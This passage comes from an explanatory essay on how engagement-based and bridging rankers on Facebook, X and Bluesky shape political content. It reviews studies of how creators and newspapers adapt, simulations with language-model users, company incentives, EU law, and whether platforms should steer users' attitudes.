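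Political parties had similar complaints. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had caused the negative share of its posts to rise from half to 80%. Spanish parties said they tried to avoid harsh attacks, but "you use what works". Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. Polish parties described a "social civil war" online, according to Stars and Stripes (2021).

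These complaints come from organizations with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame Facebook for it. The 80% is one team's estimate of its own posts. Across twelve European countries, attacks on opponents rose much less, from 5% of parties' Facebook posts before the 2014 European election to 7% before the 2019 one, and much else changed in those five years.

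The feed could also have become angrier even if nobody changed how they wrote. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) finds that the 2018 change immediately and lastingly changed the political share of people's feeds, probably because political posts start the kind of exchange that the new formula rewarded.

Politicians seem to respond to engagement, however the feed is ranked. According to *Blameocracy* (2025), tweets that blame someone make up 15% of politicians' tweets but get nearly 40% of the retweets. Formentin (2025), in *Feedback dynamics in Politics*, analysed 1.5 million tweets by members of parliament in Britain, Spain and Greece, and found that engagement with positive and negative tweets predicted the tone of later ones. Opposition members reacted more to engagement with negative tweets, and members of the government to engagement with positive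 ones. But a scandal could produce the same pattern by leading people to share angry tweets one day and giving politicians more reason to write them the next.

*From Attention to Dialogue* (2026) finds that politicians adjust how they address the other party according to their audience's reactions, but this need not make them hostile. When exchanges across party lines continue, engagement appears to favour explaining and taking the other side's perspective.

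### Newspaper headlines

Newspapers provide better evidence because the same article often has different headlines in print and online. In *Platforms as Editors*, Shen (2025) matched the two versions for eleven large US newspapers. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its algorithm to show less political content, so editors had less to gain from rewording political headlines for the platform.

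Shen measured slant by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans use more often in Congress. In the three weeks after the announcement, the online headlines of political stories moved closer to the print ones. For each point of slant in the print headline, the gap between the print and online headlines fell from 0.71 points to 0.41. Average views per post fell from about 100,000 to 73,000, but readers who saw a post were about as likely to engage with it as before. Editors therefore seem to have reacted to the ranking rather than to a change in readers' tastes.

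However, a headline closer to print is not necessarily less partisan. Another of Shen's regressions shows that when the print headline was partisan, the online headline became more partisan after the announcement, relative to other stories. The phrase count is also crude. It scored a New York Times headline about a Republican plan to "repeal" the Affordable Care Act as strongly Democratic, and the print version, about "dismantling" the Care Act, as neutral.

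Shen estimates that changes to Facebook's algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant that newspapers add online. This estimate relies on the same phrase count and on a model of how editors, readers and the algorithm behave. The evidence is stronger for the simpler finding that newspapers rewrite headlines within weeks when a platform changes what it rewards.

Creators may also respond to a reward for better content. In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook changed its ranking to favour informative posts from news publishers. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) reports that, in response, the concentration of political viewpoints in each German newspaper's posts fell by about half a standard deviation. This is the closest precedent for what advocates of bridging hope for. But a newspaper can respond by posting different articles from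 the ones it already prints, which is much easier than what an influencer whose followers came for insults would have to do under bridging.

### What a bridging ranker would teach creators

Creators would learn to tailor their posts to whatever the software measures, as they did in 2018. *CHASE* (2026) simulates this process with language models. One model ranked documents, a second rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Over 20 rounds, the features that ranked well became a worse guide to quality. The documents were not social media posts, but Diverse Approval also relied on a language model's ratings. Although approval from real opponents is harder to fake, a platform that used a model's ratings instead would let a senator's staff test twenty drafts on a similar model and post the one it rated highest for both parties.

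A penalty for toxicity might miss the posts that get the most engagement. *The Politics Attention Makes* (2026) finds that predicted engagement on X rises with a post's toxicity only up to a score of about 0.14 out of 1, then declines. An author who wants attention therefore has a reason to sneer but not to rant. The extension that Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used to hide toxic text had a cut-off of 0.3, so a platform that demoted posts above that score would still leave authors with a reason to sneer. Engagement peaks at a toxicity of about 0.31 on Bluesky, a smaller network whose default feed is chronological, so audiences can evidently reward antagonism without much help from a ranking algorithm.

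Creators' beliefs about the ranking also matter. *The Pin of Shame* (2025) interviewed creators who pin rude comments to the top of the page to embarrass the commenters. Many thought, rightly or wrongly, that the algorithm would reward the controversy. A platform that adopted bridging might have to convince these creators that the rewards had changed.

### How users and a ranking feed each other

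A ranking can become more extreme even if nobody writes anything new. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) models a list of ten news articles about one event, two from each of five political positions between extreme left and extreme right. Users arrive one at a time, click on one article, and may then like or share it. Each choice adds to the article's popularity, and the next user sees the most popular articles first.

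The chance that a user clicks on an article is proportional to

β^(10 − position) × appeal of the article's politics to that user

where β measures how much people favour the top of the list. The click then adds points to the article's popularity:

points = (1 + η if the user likes or shares it, otherwise 1) × (1 in the list for her own group, 1 − λ in the others)

The groups are left, centre and right. The parameter η is the reward for engagement, and λ is the degree of personalisation. If both are zero, every click adds one point to a single list that everybody sees. If η is 100 and λ is 1, an article that a left-wing user clicks on and shares gains 101 points in the left's list and none in the other two.

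The first experiment measured how 432 US residents behaved when articles were listed in random order. Each step up the list raised clicks by about 9%, so the top article got about 2.2 times as many as an equally appealing one at the bottom. Participants also preferred articles that matched their own politics. After clicking, people at the two political extremes liked or shared the article about half the time, compared with 30–40% for everyone else. With η at 100, an average click from someone on the extreme left is worth 51 points, and one from a centrist who shares 35% of the time is worth 36.

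In the second experiment, 1,534 people used rankings that changed as they clicked. Half of the 24 rankings had neither personalisation nor a reward for engagement, and the other half had both at full strength. The table shows the average final position of each kind of article, with 1 at the top.

| List | Extreme left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Extreme right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
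| One list for everybody, clicks only | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Personalised, left-leaning users | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Personalised, centrist users | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Personalised, right-leaning users | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Left-leaning and right-leaning users clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20% more often, mostly in place of centrist news. Centrists' clicks did not change significantly.

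The experiment changed personalisation and the reward for engagement at the same time, so it can't separate their effects. In the researchers' simulations, personalisation mattered more. The reward was also very large. A like or share counted as much as 100 extra clicks, whereas X's weights for August 2026 put a like only slightly above a click. Each combination of topic and setting had just three rankings, and people using the same ranking influence one another, so the experiment has far fewer independent results than participants.

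The paper shows how a modest difference in who reacts can change what everyone else sees. It didn't test bridging, which is ranking by agreement across divides, but the same feedback loop might help bridging. An article that both sides approved of would rise, more people would read it, and some of them would approve of it too. The loop could also keep whichever bland article got ahead early at the top.

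### Platforms populated by language models

In 2023, Petter Törnberg and colleagues tested bridging on a whole platform by replacing the users with language models. They gave the models the personas of respondents to a US election survey and had them share news and comment on each other's posts. One simulated platform showed the models popular posts from accounts they followed, another showed popular posts from everybody, and a third showed posts that users with opposing politics had liked. The third produced more constructive and less toxic conversation across party lines than the other two.

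A later simulation was less encouraging. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Törnberg let language models post, repost and follow one another. Echo chambers formed, a few accounts got most of the attention, and strongly partisan voices became more prominent. The researchers then tried six remedies. Bridging weakened the link between partisanship and attention, but it also concentrated attention on fewer accounts. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but made extreme voices more prominent. Larooij and Törnberg concluded that changing the ranking may not be enough, because people's reposts also shape whom others follow.

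Simulated users are weak evidence for either conclusion. A model told to act as a Republican imitates how Republicans write, or how others write about them, which may be a caricature. Simulated users don't get bored, lose friends or leave for another platform. Companies also train their models to be polite, which could make any feed look calmer than it would be with people. Simulated users have no feelings of warmth to measure, so they provide no evidence about affective polarisation. Simulations can still suggest side effects to check for in a field experiment, such as the concentration of attention.

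### What a company would gain or lose

In April 2020, Facebook staff proposed to Mark Zuckerberg that the company stop favouring posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook was already making this change for political and health posts, where early tests had reduced false content. According to an internal memo quoted by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg was willing to test a wider change but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of interaction.

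Bridging would probably face the same test. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a less hostile feed reduces the time users spend on X, so a company can't be sure that bridging would pass. Facebook later reduced its use of engagement signals on political posts, which shows that a company will sometimes accept a loss on a sensitive part of the feed. Lars Backstrom, the executive in charge of Facebook's ranking, said the drawbacks of those signals outweighed their benefits for such posts.

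A platform also has to keep its creators. Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, model a platform that can use attention to earn advertising money now or to encourage creators to make better posts. In their model, the most profitable feed includes some posts that aren't the best ones for the people who see them. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) shows with another model that ranking purely for users' satisfaction can lead creators to post less, which eventually reduces engagement. Neither model includes bridging, but partisan creators who lost reach under a bridging feed might similarly post less, or move to a rival platform that still rewarded them.

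The company would bear these costs, while much of the benefit would go to people who may not use its platform. This may be why companies have mostly adopted bridging in features secondary to the feed, such as Community Notes and Facebook's comments, where it displaces little content that earns money. Even if Stray and colleagues are right that bridging need not hurt a platform's business, a company still needs a positive reason to switch.

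### Feeds that users choose

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds with their own rankings. Users start with a chronological feed of the accounts they follow and can subscribe to any of thousands of these custom feeds. Bluesky also publishes every public post and like as it happens, so someone could build a diverse-approval feed from real reactions instead of a language model's guesses, if enough people from each side use the platform.

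William Brady and colleagues describe a Bluesky experiment around the 2024 US election in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026). They randomly assigned about 2,000 users to a feed ranked by engagement, a feed that gave less prominence to the most politically extreme accounts, or a chronological feed for eight weeks. Northwestern University (2026) reports that the engagement feed showed people more outrage and politics and made them worse at judging what other users considered normal. The other two feeds showed people less toxic content, and people still enjoyed using Bluesky.

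The researchers assigned participants their feeds, so the experiment doesn't show who would choose a calmer one. People who enjoy attacks on the other party have little reason to choose it. When Gauthier and colleagues studied X in 2023, about a quarter of their participants were using the chronological feed, which anyone could select. If a quarter of users chose a bridging feed, creators would still get most of their audience from the old ranking, so they would have little reason to change their posts.

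### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates how platforms rank posts but doesn't require bridging. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations. Those with at least 45 million users in the EU must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce risks to society, including risks to elections and public debate. The Act lists changes to the ranking as one way to reduce these risks, so a company could adopt bridging for that purpose.

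In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, directly challenged engagement-based ranking for the first time. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* states that TikTok's feed can harm users by showing them more and more videos about sadness, isolation or body image once they interact with a few. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos, focusing on ones that broke no law or TikTok rule. They also found that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. TikTok can contest the findings. If the Commission confirms them, it can fine the company up to 6% of its annual global revenue.

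The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, ranking by stated preference left attacks on the other side about as common as before. That finding doesn't undermine the Commission's case, which concerns mental health, but it gives advocates of bridging little reason to count the case as a victory.

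In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Its effect would depend heavily on the word "solely", because hardly any large feed uses engagement alone.

### Who may decide what a feed is for

A platform that used bridging to rank everyone's feed would be trying to change how citizens feel about one another, and most of them wouldn't have asked it to. Ovadya answers that every ranking already reflects a choice. X's engineers decided that a reply is worth ten likes, and when people switched to X's ranked feed in 2023, their opinions moved to the right, though they hadn't asked for that influence either.

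This answer shows that engagement ranking isn't neutral, but critics can accept that and still object to bridging. A newspaper has to put something on its front page, yet readers would rightly be angry if it chose stories to make them fonder of the government. An engagement ranker at least depends on what the user does, and she can stop clicking if it serves her badly. A bridging ranker may deliberately go against her choices to benefit strangers. A company that steers attitudes on purpose owes better reasons than one that does so as a side effect, and it should show that the steering works. However, the difference is much smaller once a company knows about a side effect and keeps it for the money.

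Less hostility may also not always be the right goal. Suppose a government jails journalists, and its opponents are furious. A ranker that favours posts liked by both supporters and opponents will promote many posts about road repairs and few about the arrests. Treating government and opposition as the divide to bridge assumes that each side has a reasonable case. A global company would have to judge whether that is true in dozens of countries, and some governments could punish it for a judgement they disliked.

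Even an apparently harmless goal can look partisan. Facebook said its 2018 change would make the platform healthier, but Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's 2016 digital campaign, called "healthy" a "cover word" for showing people fewer conservative videos. The change may have had the opposite effect. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that shares of local Republican parties' posts doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, though the researchers could not be sure that the algorithm was the cause.

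Brady argues in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling* that his team's Bluesky feed avoids the problem because it makes no "top-down decision about content itself" and only evens out how much each user is heard. This aim is more modest than bridging and easier to defend. But he also says the feed is meant to reduce the influence of politically extreme users. That assumes they deserve less attention than they get under engagement ranking, which a campaigner with unpopular views might dispute.

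The objection is weaker if the platform publishes its goal and formula, lets outsiders measure the effects, and allows users to switch the ranking off. But if many users switch it off, creators have less reason to adapt. Making bridging the default would probably keep most people on it, but some would stay only because they never looked at the settings, so their staying would hardly count as consent.
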